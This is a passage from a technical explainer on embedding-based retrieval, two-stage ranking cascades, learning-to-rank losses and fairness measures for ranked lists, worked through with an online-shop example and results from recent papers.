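The figure for groups of 100 is misleading. Wang, Yin and colleagues calculate the largest gap that vectors of any size can give to every group of k in a later version of *R2k is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval*, a reply first published in January 2026. For large pools it is about 1/√k, which is 0.1 for groups of 100, so no embedding could provide a gap of 0.2. With a gap of 0.1 the formula gives 335, which is still more than 256. But that result applies only if buyers might ask for every possible group of 100 listings, and nearly all of those groups are random assortments that no one would search for.

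Weller and colleagues also built a test, called LIMIT, to check whether simple requests cause trouble in practice. It has 50,000 short profiles of invented people and 1,000 questions of the form "who likes quokkas?", each with exactly two right answers. The answers come from 46 of the profiles, paired in almost every possible way. The best single-vector models struggled to get 20% of the right answers into their top 100 results. When the test included only those 46 profiles, no model got 60% of the right answers into its top two.

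BM25 was almost perfect on the full test, since the questions and profiles use the same words. When the researchers replaced the words in the profiles of the small version with synonyms, BM25's score fell by 89%, and the score of Qwen3, an embedding model, fell by 39%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that read all 46 profiles and all the questions at once, answered them all correctly. A good ranking stage could therefore solve the task if retrieval gave it the right candidates.

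Researchers have since disputed why the embedding models did so badly. Archish S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* that vectors of 2k + 1 numbers can separate every group of k documents, however large the pool. For LIMIT that means five numbers, and the models that failed had up to 4,096. This does not contradict Weller's theorem, which requires a score gap of a fixed size. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* that, for LIMIT's 50,000 documents, the 2k + 1 construction guarantees a gap of about 10⁻²⁰, which is too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to register.

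Bangachev and colleagues also proved that the dimension needed for a gap close to the largest possible is proportional to k × log(n/k), where k is the group size and n is the pool size. For groups of 100, a pool of a billion would need about 1.75 times as many numbers per vector as a pool of a million. Vector size is therefore not much of an obstacle when a request has few relevant items, even in very large pools.

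Training is therefore the more likely cause. S and colleagues retrained models on part of LIMIT, which raised the single-vector models' recall@10 on the rest from about 1% to 40%. Weller and colleagues had reached only 2.8%, but their test was harder because its attributes did not appear in the training data. However, the recall@100 of S and colleagues' retrained models on MS MARCO, a standard web-search collection, dropped by more than 40%.

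In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) assessed the document vectors separately from the request encoder, the network that turns requests into vectors. They fixed the document vectors and, for each request in 20 datasets, used an optimiser given the right answers to look for the best possible request vector. These vectors reached at least 95% recall on nearly all the datasets. Trained request encoders rarely exceeded 50% and often stayed below 25%, even after further training on the same kind of request.

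The 95% is less impressive than it sounds, because a vector with hundreds of numbers can nearly always be fitted to pick out a few relevant documents. The encoders did not generalize to new requests. On BRIGHT, a set of hard questions that share few words with their answers, the retrained Qwen3 model had a recall of 98% on the questions it trained on and 25% on the others. Wikum and colleagues also proved that some retrieval tasks are extremely hard to learn for any method that uses only averages over the training data, though they constructed those tasks for the proof and real ones may be easier.

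Multi-vector models, which store one vector for each word or word fragment, do better on these tests. For each word of the request, they find the most similar word in the document, then add up or average those similarities. On LIMIT, Wikum and colleagues' retrained multi-vector model had a recall of 99.8% on new questions, compared with 6.8% for the single-vector Qwen3.

Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, gave the clearest evidence that training is not the whole explanation. They proved that for certain patterns of relevance, a single vector has to be exponentially larger than a set of vectors that does the same job. They based a shopping test, ANDOR, on these patterns. Its requests combine several conditions that can each be met in several ways, such as curtains that are green or blue and also linen or cotton. After retraining, multi-vector models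 still found about twice as many of the right products as single-vector ones. The gap persisted even when one network learned to produce both kinds of embedding together.

Those requests resemble the filters on a shop's search page, so the result matters for retailers. But multi-vector models aren't necessarily better at everything, as *NeoMME* (2026) points out. They also need far more storage. If each listing has 100 words, the shop would store 100 million vectors instead of one million. Slow search has also limited their use, although *LEMUR* (2026) describes a method that converts the problem into single-vector search and runs about ten times as fast as earlier methods.

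### Merging sources under a fixed K

Word matching and embeddings miss different listings, so a system that uses both can find more. According to VentureBeat, Weller and colleagues recommend this hybrid search. Feeds add other sources, such as locally popular posts on Instagram. Candidates from all these sources must fit in the same K places.

The scores from different sources aren't comparable. A BM25 score might be 14.2, while the inner product of two vectors of length 1 is never above 1. One solution is to give each source a quota. The shop might take 250 listings from BM25, 200 from the two-tower model and 50 from a list of new arrivals. If 80 of the two-tower model's listings are also among BM25's 250, only 420 different listings remain, and the shop has to decide which source fills the other 80 places. With K fixed at 500, raising one source's quota means lowering another's. If the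 shop doubles the quota for new arrivals to 100 by cutting BM25's to 200, a listing that BM25 ranked 240th drops out unless another source also found it.

The alternative is to combine the sources into one order. Reciprocal rank fusion, a common method, ignores the scores and uses only each listing's place in each source's list:

fused score = Σ 1 ÷ (60 + place)

Under reciprocal rank fusion with a constant of 60, a listing that BM25 ranks first but the embedding model doesn't return scores 1/61, or 0.016. A listing that both rank 40th scores 2/100, or 0.020, and so ranks higher. Fusion therefore favours listings that several sources return. Quotas protect listings that only one source can find, such as a new arrival with an unusual title.

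Hard filters applied after retrieval reduce the number of candidates. If the shop retrieves 500 listings and then removes the 20% that are out of stock, the ranking stage gets 400. The simple fix is to retrieve 625, so that about 500 remain, but this becomes wasteful when a filter is strict. If only 2% of listings ship to the buyer's country, the shop would have to retrieve 25,000 to keep 500. It would do better to filter first and compare the request with all 20,000 listings that pass.

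The shop can also apply the filter while it searches the index. With the partitioned index, ten lists of 1,000 listings each would contain only about 200 that ship to the buyer, so the system would have to search about 25 lists to fill its 500 places. If it always stops at ten, buyers in that country get a smaller candidate set than everyone else, and some sellers who do ship there are left out even though places remain empty.

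## How candidates are ranked, and how the two stages affect each other

Once the shop has its candidates, the ranking model scores each one and the shop sorts them by score. Engineers usually train this model with a method called learning to rank. They collect past lists in which they know some items were good, because people bought them or graders approved them. They then adjust the model until sorting by its scores puts those items near the top.

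### Three kinds of loss

Training needs a loss, a number that falls as the model's scores get better. nDCG is hard to use directly as a loss because it changes only when two items swap places, so a small adjustment to the model usually leaves it unchanged. Engineers therefore use smoother substitutes. A pointwise loss compares each item's score with that item's label, a pairwise loss compares the scores of two items, and a listwise loss uses the whole list at once.

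Suppose the shop showed a buyer three listings, A, B and C, and the buyer bought A. Call their scores a, b and c, and let σ(s) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−s), which turns a score into a probability. The most common loss of each kind is then:

pointwise = −log σ(a) − log(1 − σ(b)) − log(1 − σ(c))

pairwise = log(1 + e^(b − a)) + log(1 + e^(c − a))

listwise = −log(e^a ÷ (e^a + e^b + e^c))

The listwise loss has the same form as the one for two-tower models, but with three listings instead of the whole pool. The fraction inside it is the probability that A belongs in first place, as *RankFormer* (2023) explains. The table shows all three losses for two models, and lower is better.

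| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of A, B and C | 0, 0.5, −1 | −2, −3, −4 |
| The same scores as probabilities | 50%, 62%, 27% | 12%, 5%, 2% |
| Listing in first place | B | A |
| Pointwise loss | 1.98 | 2.19 |
| Pairwise loss | 1.29 | 0.44 |
| Listwise loss | 1.10 | 0.41 |

Model 2 puts the right listing first, but the pointwise loss is lower for Model 1 because Model 2 gave a low probability to a sale that happened. The other two losses depend only on the differences between scores. According to a 2019 survey, *A Deep Look into Neural Ranking Models for Information Retrieval*, researchers generally consider pointwise losses less effective for ordering. The advantage of pointwise losses is that the scores can be interpreted as quantities such as the chance of a click. Engineers can add terms to any of these losses, such as penalties for unfair rankings.

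### Reading the request and the item together

In text search the ranking model is often a cross-encoder. It joins the request and the listing into one text and runs a transformer that relates every word to every other word, and a final layer produces one score. If a buyer asks for curtains without lining, a cross-encoder can connect "without lining" to the words "fully lined" in a listing. A two-tower model stores the listing's vector in advance, and that vector may contain little information about the lining.

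Recommenders gain something similar from data about a user and an item together, such as how often this buyer has looked at this seller's goods. Meta says such features are usually the most powerful. Its two-tower models can't use them, because an item's vector would then differ for every user and Meta couldn't store it in advance.

A general-purpose language model can also rank, often without any training on the shop's own data. Oosterhuis and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Flash in two ways. In the pointwise version, they asked the model whether a document was relevant and used the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" as the score. Most of these probabilities were close to 0 or 1, which makes a long list hard to order.

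In the pairwise version, a model estimates the probability that one passage is more relevant than another. The estimate depends partly on which passage comes first, so the full method runs each pair in both orders. Suppose the model gives A a 70% chance of beating B when A comes first, and gives B a 40% chance of beating A when B comes first. A's chance in the second order is then 60%, and its result against B is the average of the two, 65%. A passage's score is the sum of its results against all the others. Other systems prompt a language model to write out the order of a whole group of documents.

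### Adding up predicted actions

Feeds usually rank items by a weighted sum of predicted user actions, as X's does. Instagram's Explore page also uses a weighted sum, with positive weights for clicks and likes and a negative weight for requests to see less of a post.

The weights can matter as much as the predictions. Suppose the shop predicts that a buyer has a 10% chance of clicking on listing A and a 1% chance of buying it, and a 6% chance of clicking on listing B and a 2% chance of buying it. If a click has a weight of 1, A ranks higher when a purchase has a weight below 4, and B ranks higher when the weight is above 4.

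This sum ranks candidates reliably only if its inputs are accurate probabilities. With a purchase weight of 3, A scores 0.13 and B scores 0.12. Adding 1 to every purchase score before σ turns it into a probability changes the purchase probabilities to 2.7% for A and 5.3% for B, and B overtakes A, 0.22 to 0.18. A pairwise loss is the same before and after the shift, so training with it alone would not fix the error. *Regression Compatible Listwise Objectives for Calibrated Ranking with Binary Relevance* (2022) calls this property translation invariance. The property helps explain why click prediction commonly uses the pointwise loss, even though the other two are better at ordering.

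Engineers choose the weights by experiment. Meta can tune them on live traffic, which sometimes takes more than a month, or use past experiments to estimate what a change would do. In an article on Twitter's earlier code release, the Knight First Amendment Institute noted that predicted negative feedback had a high weight and that platforms often change such weights. Twitter had already changed its published weights once.

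### What the ranking model learns from

A ranking model learns mostly from items that users saw. Users never saw the items that retrieval missed, so there is no record of whether anyone would have wanted them. This selection effect causes problems when retrieval changes.

Suppose the shop has so far retrieved listings only by matching words. The small sellers it found were mostly those who had crammed their titles with keywords, and buyers bought 1% of their listings when they saw them, against 2% for large sellers. The ranking model learned to rely on the size of the seller. The shop then adds embeddings to its retrieval stage, which brings in two new kinds of listing:

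| Newly retrieved listings | Predicted purchase rate | Rate if buyers saw them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linen samples from large sellers | 2% | 0.1% | They reach the page, and buyers ignore them |
| Well-made drapes from small sellers | 1% | 3% | They stay off the page |

The error about the samples tends to correct itself, because the next round of training will include buyers who ignored them, but the error about the drapes can last indefinitely, because buyers never see them and so produce no new data. The shop now retrieves the right listings but still doesn't sell them, so an engineer who compared sales before and after the change might conclude that the new retrieval method was no good. The shop can break the loop by deliberately showing a few listings it is unsure about, though these take up places on the page.

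The same log often trains the retrieval stage too, so errors at ranking can also spread backwards.

### Stages that work well alone

If each stage can be misled by the other, it isn't safe to judge them separately. Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2021), in *On component interactions in two-stage recommender systems*, studied this with several retrievers that each pass on one item and a ranking model that picks one to show. They divided the system's regret, meaning the value it loses by not showing the best item, into two parts:

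regret = (best item in the pool − best candidate) + (best candidate − item shown)

The ranking model is responsible only for the second part. Hron and colleagues proved that if a ranking algorithm comes close to the best available option even when an adversary chooses the options, that guarantee holds with any set of retrievers. Such algorithms deliberately try options whose value is still uncertain. The shop's model does not, so the guarantee wouldn't help the drapes.

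The retrievers have no such guarantee. One of their counterexamples can be retold with three listings, where retriever P covers listing 1 and retriever Q covers listings 2 and 3. Q has only two features for each listing and scores it by a weighted sum of them.

| | Listing 1 | Listing 2 | Listing 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average value to buyers | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Feature 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Feature 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
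| Q's score after training on all three | −0.375 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Q's score after training on its own two | not needed | 0.5 | 1 |

When Q trains on all three listings, its weight for feature 2 has to suit both listing 1 and listing 3, and the best compromise is 0.375. Q therefore sends listing 2 to the ranking model, which also gets listing 1 from P. The ranking model correctly picks listing 2, and buyers get a value of 0.5, less than the average of 0.58 from showing a listing at random. More data would not help, because Q reaches these scores even with unlimited data. Q used part of its limited capacity on listing 1, which P always sends anyway.

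Training Q only on its own listings solves this case, but Hron and colleagues built a similar one with four listings in which that method fails and training on all the listings works. Neither standard way of training retrievers therefore always works. Both cases were designed to be difficult, though, and they use linear models and a system that shows one item at a time.

In simulations on artificial data and Amazon product data, however, two-stage systems did much better than the same limited retrievers working alone, and they usually improved as retrievers were added. About 10% of the Amazon options were correct, so even ten retrievers choosing at random from separate pools would include a correct one about 65% of the time, and a ranking model with all the features could then pick it out. Most of the regret came from retrieval when there were few retrievers and from ranking when there were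 many. Retrievers that are poor alone can therefore work well together, as long as their mistakes differ.

Hron and colleagues then let the system learn which retriever should specialise in which items. This improved top-five precision and recall in most settings, compared with dividing the items at random. It did less well with the smallest training sets, and the researchers had no production system to test it on.

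### Matching the training data to the candidates

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization Error Bounds for Two-stage Recommender Systems with Tree Structure*, looked at the selection effect from the ranking side. They assumed one right item per request and split the error rate as follows:

E = E(retrieval) + E(ranking) × (1 − E(retrieval))

Here E(ranking) is the error rate on requests for which the right item is among the candidates. If retrieval misses the right item on 20% of requests and the ranking model errs on 35% of the rest, the system errs on 48% of all requests. Ranking the whole pool would be better only if it gave an error rate below 48%, and the ranking model usually does worse on the whole pool than on the candidates.

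Zhang and colleagues also proved a limit on the ranking error. The limit includes a penalty that grows with the difference between the data the model trained on and the data it meets in use. The obvious remedy is to train the ranking model only on examples whose right item the retrieval stage would have found. They tried this on two public datasets, with a retriever that searches a tree of items:

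| Share of requests with the right item first | K = 40 | K = 80 | K = 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind, all training data | 65.0% | 59.7% | 56.1% |
| Mind, matched training data | 65.7% | 60.3% | 56.4% |
| Movie, all training data | 35.2% | 34.6% | 34.5% |
| Movie, matched training data | 35.6% | 35.0% | 34.9% |

Matching helped every time, but by less than one percentage point. On Mind, the choice of K mattered far more, and deeper candidate sets gave worse results, much as Jacob and colleagues found for text search. Matching also discards training data, and Zhang and colleagues found that the retriever typically needed a recall above 10% for the benefit to outweigh this loss.

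Matching also ties the ranking model more closely to one version of retrieval. If the shop's retrieval stage misses small sellers' listings more often than large sellers', matching removes a larger share of small sellers' sales from the training data. Removing those sales may suit the current candidates but become a mistake when retrieval changes.

### Beyond a plain top-K cut

In an ordinary cascade, the ranking model discards the order in which the candidates arrived, but the compound system of Oosterhuis and colleagues uses that order in its scoring. Each of BM25's top 1,000 documents starts with a default score based on its rank. The system learns which documents and pairs of documents to ask a language model about, and each answer adds a learned amount to the scores. Training minimises a combination of ranking error and the number of language model calls.

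| Calls per query | One question per document | Each pair compared once | Compound system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.411 | 0.379 | 0.384 |
| 1,000 | 0.483 | 0.404 | 0.502 |
| 10,000 | – | 0.451 | 0.519 |
| 100,000 | – | 0.513 | 0.534 |

The figures are nDCG over the first 100 results. The compound system did better with 10,000 calls than the pairwise method did with 100,000. It also did better than comparing every pair among all 1,000 documents, probably because it combines several kinds of evidence. Below about 200 calls, it did worse than asking about the top documents one at a time, and the researchers could not find out why.

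The first ranking therefore continues to affect the results after the candidates are chosen. The plain cascade treats the listings ranked 4th and 400th the same once both are candidates. In the compound system, the 400th may get a lower default score and fewer comparisons. This saves a lot of computing, but a listing that BM25 ranked low because of its wording is at a greater disadvantage.

### Training the stages together

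Many companies first tried to align the stages by having the first-stage model, which uses less compute, copy the second-stage model. On Explore, Meta trains its first-stage ranker to predict which posts the second stage will put in its top K. Using the same scoring formula in both stages is not enough to align them, as *UniRec* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed at Kuaishou. It set the ranking score to 1.5 × P(click) + 2 × P(like) + 3 × P(long view), then tried many different weights for the pre-ranking stage on 10,000 requests. The two orders agreed best when the pre-ranking weights differed from the ranking weights, because the stages work on different candidates and their predictions differ in quality.

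Kong and colleagues instead trained both scoring formulas at once, with a pairwise loss that also teaches pre-ranking to reproduce the ranking stage's order. In a nine-week trial, total watch time rose by 0.675% and the number of active users by 0.189%. Long videos tend to collect more watch time because they are long, so joint training allowed both stages to improve their scores by promoting long videos as a class. To control this side effect, the team added a term that compares each video with others of similar length.

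ByteDance went further in *OneTrans-V2* (2026), which trains retrieval, pre-ranking and ranking as three tasks of one transformer. The transformer processes the user's history once, and each stage adds its own information about the items. Retrieval generates item codes, as in OneRec, but pre-ranking and ranking remain separate stages. In a live trial, the value of goods sold per user rose by 9.74%. Part of this gain came from using a larger model, which did 2.4 times as much arithmetic per request as the three models it replaced.

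A separate test isolated the effect of training the stages together by keeping the design and number of parameters the same. The share of requests for which retrieval's top guess was right rose by 15.4%. The ranking stages improved by only about 0.3% on a measure of how often a clicked item outscores an unclicked one for the same user. ByteDance also trained pre-ranking to imitate ranking. With both changes, the overlap between the two stages' top tens rose by 31.4% in relative terms.

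Two other papers from 2026 report gains from joint models but give less evidence about joint training itself. Lipkina (2026), in *Gryphon-v2*, reports that one model at Yandex Music replaced more than 15 candidate sources and two ranking stages, and that active users rose by 1.41%. Because that trial changed the whole system at once, it doesn't isolate the effect of joint training. Miao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *LIFT*, improved on earlier joint models by 4.9% and 3.6% on two public datasets, but that comparison doesn't establish that joint models beat separate ones.

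Joint training can make the stages' rankings agree, but it does not remove the selection effect. Kuaishou's method can pass on the ranking stage's ordering only for videos that passed pre-ranking, because the others have no ranking score. ByteDance trains both of its ranking stages only on items that users saw. If the shop trained its stages this way, the well-made drapes would still have no sales data, and a pre-ranking model that copied the ranking model's low scores for them could drop them a stage earlier.

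## What fairness means for a ranked list

In the shop example, the well-made drapes sold nothing because buyers never saw them. Most research on fairness in rankings deals with this kind of loss. Researchers treat users' attention as a limited resource that a ranking divides among items, but disagree about which division is fair.

### Exposure and merit

To calculate an item's exposure, the attention it can expect from its place in the list, the usual formula gives place j a weight of

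weight(j) = 1 ÷ log₂(1 + j)

These are the weights that nDCG uses, so second place counts for 0.63 of first. Places that users never see have a weight of zero, so a listing that retrieval missed has no exposure. If the system varies the order from one visitor to the next, exposure is an average over the lists:

exposure(i) = Σⱼ P(item i is in place j) × weight(j)

Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, interpret the weight as the share of users who look at that place, which a company can measure by experiment. The logarithm is only a convention, and Raj and Ekstrand (2020), in *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics*, list several alternatives. In one of them, satisfied users stop reading, so a good item in first place lowers the exposure of everything below it.

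An item's merit is the quality that justifies its exposure. Merit usually means relevance, which here is the probability that a user who makes the request wants the item.

A shop has two listings, A from a large seller with relevance 0.80 and B from a small seller with relevance 0.78. If the shop sorts by relevance, A always comes first. When the second position gets 0.63 times as much exposure as the first, A gets 1 ÷ 1.63, or 61%, of the total and B gets 39%. A is 2.6% more relevant than B but gets 58% more exposure.

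Singh and Joachims give a similar example with six job applicants. Three men have relevance 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and three women have 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. Sorting gives the men an average exposure of 0.71 and the women 0.39, which is 45% less. (The paper puts the gap at 30%, but its own weights give 45%.)

### A minimum share of the top places

The simplest fairness requirement is that at least p × k of the top k places go to items from a group G, where p is the group's minimum share. *Fairness in Ranking* (2024) uses a version with a lower and an upper limit for every group, rounding the lower limit down and the upper limit up.

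A minimum share ensures that the group appears, but not that users notice it. If the shop meets a minimum of four places in ten for small sellers by giving them places 7 to 10, they get 40% of the places but 27% of the exposure. A stricter version applies the minimum to every prefix, meaning the first place, the first two, the first three and so on.

*Fairness in Ranking*, a survey by Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich (2022), compares the two versions using eight college applicants, half of them women, who compete for four interviews. The top four by score are a man, a man, a woman and a man. Replacing the last man with the next woman gives women half of the interviews. To give them half of the first two places as well, the college must swap the second man and the first woman.

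Requiring the exact share in every prefix is rather strict, since even a fair lottery produces runs of one group. *FA\*IR* (Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues, 2017) uses a statistical test instead. A list fails if, at any prefix, it has so few items from the group that random draws, each picking the group with probability p, would produce that few or fewer at most 10% of the time. With p = 0.4, a list needs at least one member of the group in the first five places and two in the first nine, before any correction for testing many prefixes at once.

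They applied these thresholds to results from XING, a German job platform, in January 2017. The top ten for "copywriter" had one woman, in seventh place, and failed. The list for "economist" had a woman in first place and then nine men, so it also failed. The list for "market research analyst" had eight women and two men, and it passed with men as the minority. With p = 0.5 it would have needed three men to pass.

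The value of p has to come from outside the ranking, for example from a law. Spain requires women to make up at least 40% of the candidates in larger voting districts.

### Exposure for groups

Two other requirements compare average exposure, E, between groups. The simpler one requires equal exposure:

E(G₁) = E(G₂)

The other requires exposure in proportion to average merit, M:

E(G₁) ÷ M(G₁) = E(G₂) ÷ M(G₂)

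The result depends on which items the averages cover, a choice that matters a great deal when retrieval has already removed some of them.

For listings A and B, equal exposure means putting each on top in half of the lists. Under proportionality, A gets 0.80 ÷ 1.58, or 50.6%, of the exposure and B gets 49.4%. A gets 61.3% in first place and 38.7% in second, so the shop should put A first in about 53% of lists. This reduces the relevance buyers see, weighted by position, by only 0.3%.

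Equal exposure and proportionality conflict whenever the groups differ in merit, because both equations can hold only if M(G₁) = M(G₂). Singh and Joachims illustrate the effect by lowering the women's relevance to 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 and leaving the men's at about 0.8. Equal exposure still produces the same lists, but roughly every second applicant is now a poor match. Employers lose about a fifth of the list's value, compared with 0.4% when the applicants were nearly equal.

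Exposure can't always be exactly proportional to relevance. If B's relevance were 0.40, A's proportional share of the exposure would be 67%, but A would get only 61% even if it always ranked first.

Singh and Joachims also define a version based on clicks, which they model as exposure times relevance. Each group's average clicks must be proportional to its average merit. This works for groups but not for single items. If an item's exposure times its relevance must be proportional to its relevance, every item needs the same exposure, so the system must order the items at random.

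Different papers use different names for these requirements. Singh and Joachims call proportional exposure a "disparate treatment" constraint and proportional clicks a "disparate impact" constraint, borrowing terms from discrimination law. Raj and Ekstrand object that exposure is itself an impact the system has on sellers, and they rename both measures.

### Exposure for individuals

A group can get its fair share of exposure while most of its members get none. If ten small sellers have equally good listings and one of them gets all of the group's exposure, the group average is the same as if they had shared it equally.

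Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *Equity of Attention*, apply proportionality to each item. Over a series of rankings, the ratio of total attention to total relevance must be the same for every item. The ratio is then also the same for any group of items.

Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness*, separate inequality between groups from inequality within them. On three datasets, they found that methods with similar total scores could differ in which kind dominated. The methods' fairness ranking also reversed repeatedly when the measure gave more weight to the most exposed sellers and less to the least exposed. If a company reports a single fairness score, that score may therefore depend as much on the formula it chose as on its results.

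A fixed list can't treat equally relevant items equally, since one has to come first, so individual fairness requires lists that vary. Biega and colleagues let an item's shortfall in exposure in one ranking be made up in a later one, even if the later ranking answers a different request. Diaz, Mitra and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure*, warn that a system could then make up an item's shortfall by showing it for requests it doesn't suit, so they measure exposure separately for each request.

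Diaz and colleagues also use a different target, under which items with the same relevance grade should get equal expected exposure and items with a higher grade should always come first. If graders mark both A and B "relevant", each should get 50% of the exposure. If A is one grade higher, it should get 61%, the same share it gets from sorting by relevance. This target avoids the assumption that exposure should be proportional to relevance, but the outcome depends on how fine the grading scale is.

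### Pairwise accuracy

Pairwise accuracy is the probability that the system ranks an item the user clicked above another relevant item the user did not click. *Fairness in Recommendation Ranking through Pairwise Comparisons* (Beutel, Chen and colleagues, 2019) requires it to be the same for clicked items from each group, among clicks that led to similar engagement, such as viewing time.

They show with two lists why one overall figure is not enough. Groups A and B have three items each.

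| List, from first place to last | Item clicked | Pairs won overall | Against its own group | Against the other group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2, A3, B1, A1, B2, B3 | A1 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 3 |
| A1, A2, A3, B1, B2, B3 | B1 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 3 |

Overall accuracy is the same, but the second list puts every B item below every A item, even though the user wanted one of the B items. Beutel and colleagues therefore also measure accuracy within and between groups.

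In a large production recommender at Google, a sensitive group made up about 0.2% of items. All other items had an advantage of 8.3% on the overall measure, but 35.6% in comparisons between the groups.

The researchers got these figures by showing two randomly chosen candidates in second and third place, in random order, for a small share of requests. *Pairwise accuracy* needs data only on such samples, whereas exposure measures in their original form need data on the complete ranking, as *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) points out. But pairwise accuracy ignores position, so a mistake between first and second place counts as much as one between 400th and 401st. It also covers only items that retrieval found, and Beutel and colleagues say they assume retrieval is "in some sense" fair.

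Accurate probabilities do not guarantee equal pairwise accuracy. Suppose buyers click on 5% of the large sellers' listings they see and 4% of the small sellers'. A model that predicts 5% for every large seller's listing and 4% for every small seller's is right on average for both groups. Yet it ranks every small seller's listing below every large seller's, including the small sellers' listings that buyers want.

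The table applies each requirement to A and B, assuming that the shop can't tell which buyers want which listing.

| Requirement | Question it answers | Lists with A on top | Exposure of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, sort by relevance | Which order is best for buyers on average? | 100% | 61.3% and 38.7% |
| Minimum share of the top two | Does each group appear? | Any share | Any possible split |
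| Equal exposure | Do the groups get the same attention? | 50% | 50% and 50% |
| Exposure in proportion to merit | Does attention match relevance? | 53% | 50.6% and 49.4% |
| Equal pairwise accuracy between groups | If a buyer wants only one listing, is it as likely to come first whichever group it is from? | 50% | 50% and 50% |

Equal exposure and equal pairwise accuracy give the same answer here only because the shop can't tell its buyers apart. If it could, it would show A first to buyers who want only A and B first to buyers who want only B. Pairwise accuracy would be perfect for both groups, and exposure would depend on how many buyers want each listing.

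### Fairness to users, and diversity

The requirements so far concern item-side fairness, which is fairness to the sellers, applicants or authors whose items the system ranks. User-side fairness is fairness to the people who receive the results.

Suppose 60% of buyers who search for curtains want blackout curtains, 40% want sheer ones, and the page has room for three listings. Each blackout listing has an average relevance of 0.6 and each sheer listing 0.4, so sorting by relevance fills the page with blackout curtains, and 40% of buyers get nothing they want.

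Wang and Joachims (2020), in *User Fairness, Item Fairness, and Diversity for Rankings in Two-Sided Markets*, measure user fairness by summing a function of each user group's benefit, such as its logarithm, weighted by group size. Because the logarithm rises steeply near zero, helping a group that gets almost nothing adds more to the total than helping one that already gets a lot. The shop would therefore show some sheer curtains. Small sellers could still be missing from the page if large sellers have the best listings of both kinds.

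Diversity is a property of each single list. A diverse page covers several things the user might want, because the system doesn't know which one applies. Suppose that only two places are visible, and compare two policies:

- Half of buyers see two blackout listings, and the other half see two sheer ones.
- Every buyer sees one of each.

Both policies can give every listing the same exposure and every user group the same average benefit, so they can be equal in item-side and user-side fairness, but only the second gives diverse pages. Conversely, a page with blackout, sheer and linen curtains is diverse even if one large seller supplies them all.

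According to Singh and Joachims, diversity serves the user, whereas item-side fairness is for the sake of the items themselves, even if it makes the ranking somewhat less useful to the user. Zehlike and colleagues add in their survey that diversity is a technical concept that can express several fairness goals, while fairness always depends on a set of values.

Wang and Joachims tested the three aims on 100 films, 20 with Black leads and 80 with white leads. They grouped the items (films) by the lead actor's race and the users into men and women. Lower is better for item unfairness, and higher is better for the other measures.

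| What the system optimised | Benefit to users | Item unfairness | User fairness | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to users alone | 1.518 | 0.186 | 1.447 | 1.016 |
| Benefit to users, with item-side fairness required | 1.509 | 0.000 | 1.437 | 1.010 |
| User-side fairness | 1.498 | 0.193 | 1.476 | 1.052 |
| Diversity | 1.428 | 0.185 | 1.390 | 1.214 |

Optimising user-side fairness made the results slightly less fair to the films, and optimising diversity made them less fair to users. The sizes of these effects are weak evidence about real audiences, because the researchers invented the two groups' tastes in genres. But Wang and Joachims also proved that a system that pursues any one of the three aims can fail on the other two.

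### When the estimate of merit is wrong

Proportional exposure is only as fair as the merit estimates it uses. Singh, Kempe and Joachims argue in *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* that algorithms never observe true merit, only imperfect signs of it such as star ratings, and that this uncertainty is a primary cause of unfairness. In the shop's example, allocating exposure in proportion to the model's predictions would give the linen samples twice as much as the drapes, although buyers would actually buy the drapes 30 times as often.

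Users' prejudices can also lower an item's measured relevance. Singh and Joachims note that the 0.03 relevance gap between the male and female applicants could exist because 3% of employers are biased against women. Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues give the example of ranking pilots by hours flown, when Black pilots have had fewer opportunities to fly.

Better statistics can remove some of the bias in relevance estimates. Singh and Joachims point to methods that learn relevance from clicks while correcting for each item's position. These methods would not correct for employers who see a woman's profile and skip it because she is a woman. When people suspect bias but can't confidently correct it, Biega and colleagues suggest equal attention regardless of relevance. This protects against a bad estimate but discards any real information in it.

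Proportionality also has an advantage over sorting here. It would show the drapes to some buyers, whose purchases would correct the estimate.

### Exposure is not the same as benefit

*Fair Ranking as Fair Division* (Saito and Joachims, 2022) makes two criticisms of proportional exposure. The first is that nobody has justified making exposure proportional to merit rather than, say, to the square of merit. Using the square would change little for A and B but a lot for items whose merits differ more. With relevance 0.80 and 0.40, the first item's share of exposure would rise from 67% to 80%.

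Their second criticism is that exposure to people who don't want an item is worth little to its seller. A hiring site could give men and women equal exposure while mostly showing men for high-paying jobs and women for low-paying ones. Saito and Joachims therefore measure impact, such as the expected number of interested users who see the item.

In one example, two users each see one item. User 1 finds item 1 relevant with probability 0.8 and item 2 with probability 0.3. For user 2, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.4. Adding each item's probabilities across the two users gives item 1 a merit of 1.3 and item 2 a merit of 0.7.

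| Rule | Impact on item 1 | Impact on item 2 | Total benefit to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort by relevance | 1.30 | 0.00 | 1.30 |
| Exposure in proportion to merit | 0.95 | 0.28 | 1.23 |
| Random order | 0.65 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Largest product of impacts | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.20 |

Proportional exposure leaves item 2 worse off than random order would. Only user 2 sees it, 70% of the time, so its impact is 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28. If it had item 1's positions instead, its impact would be 0.42.

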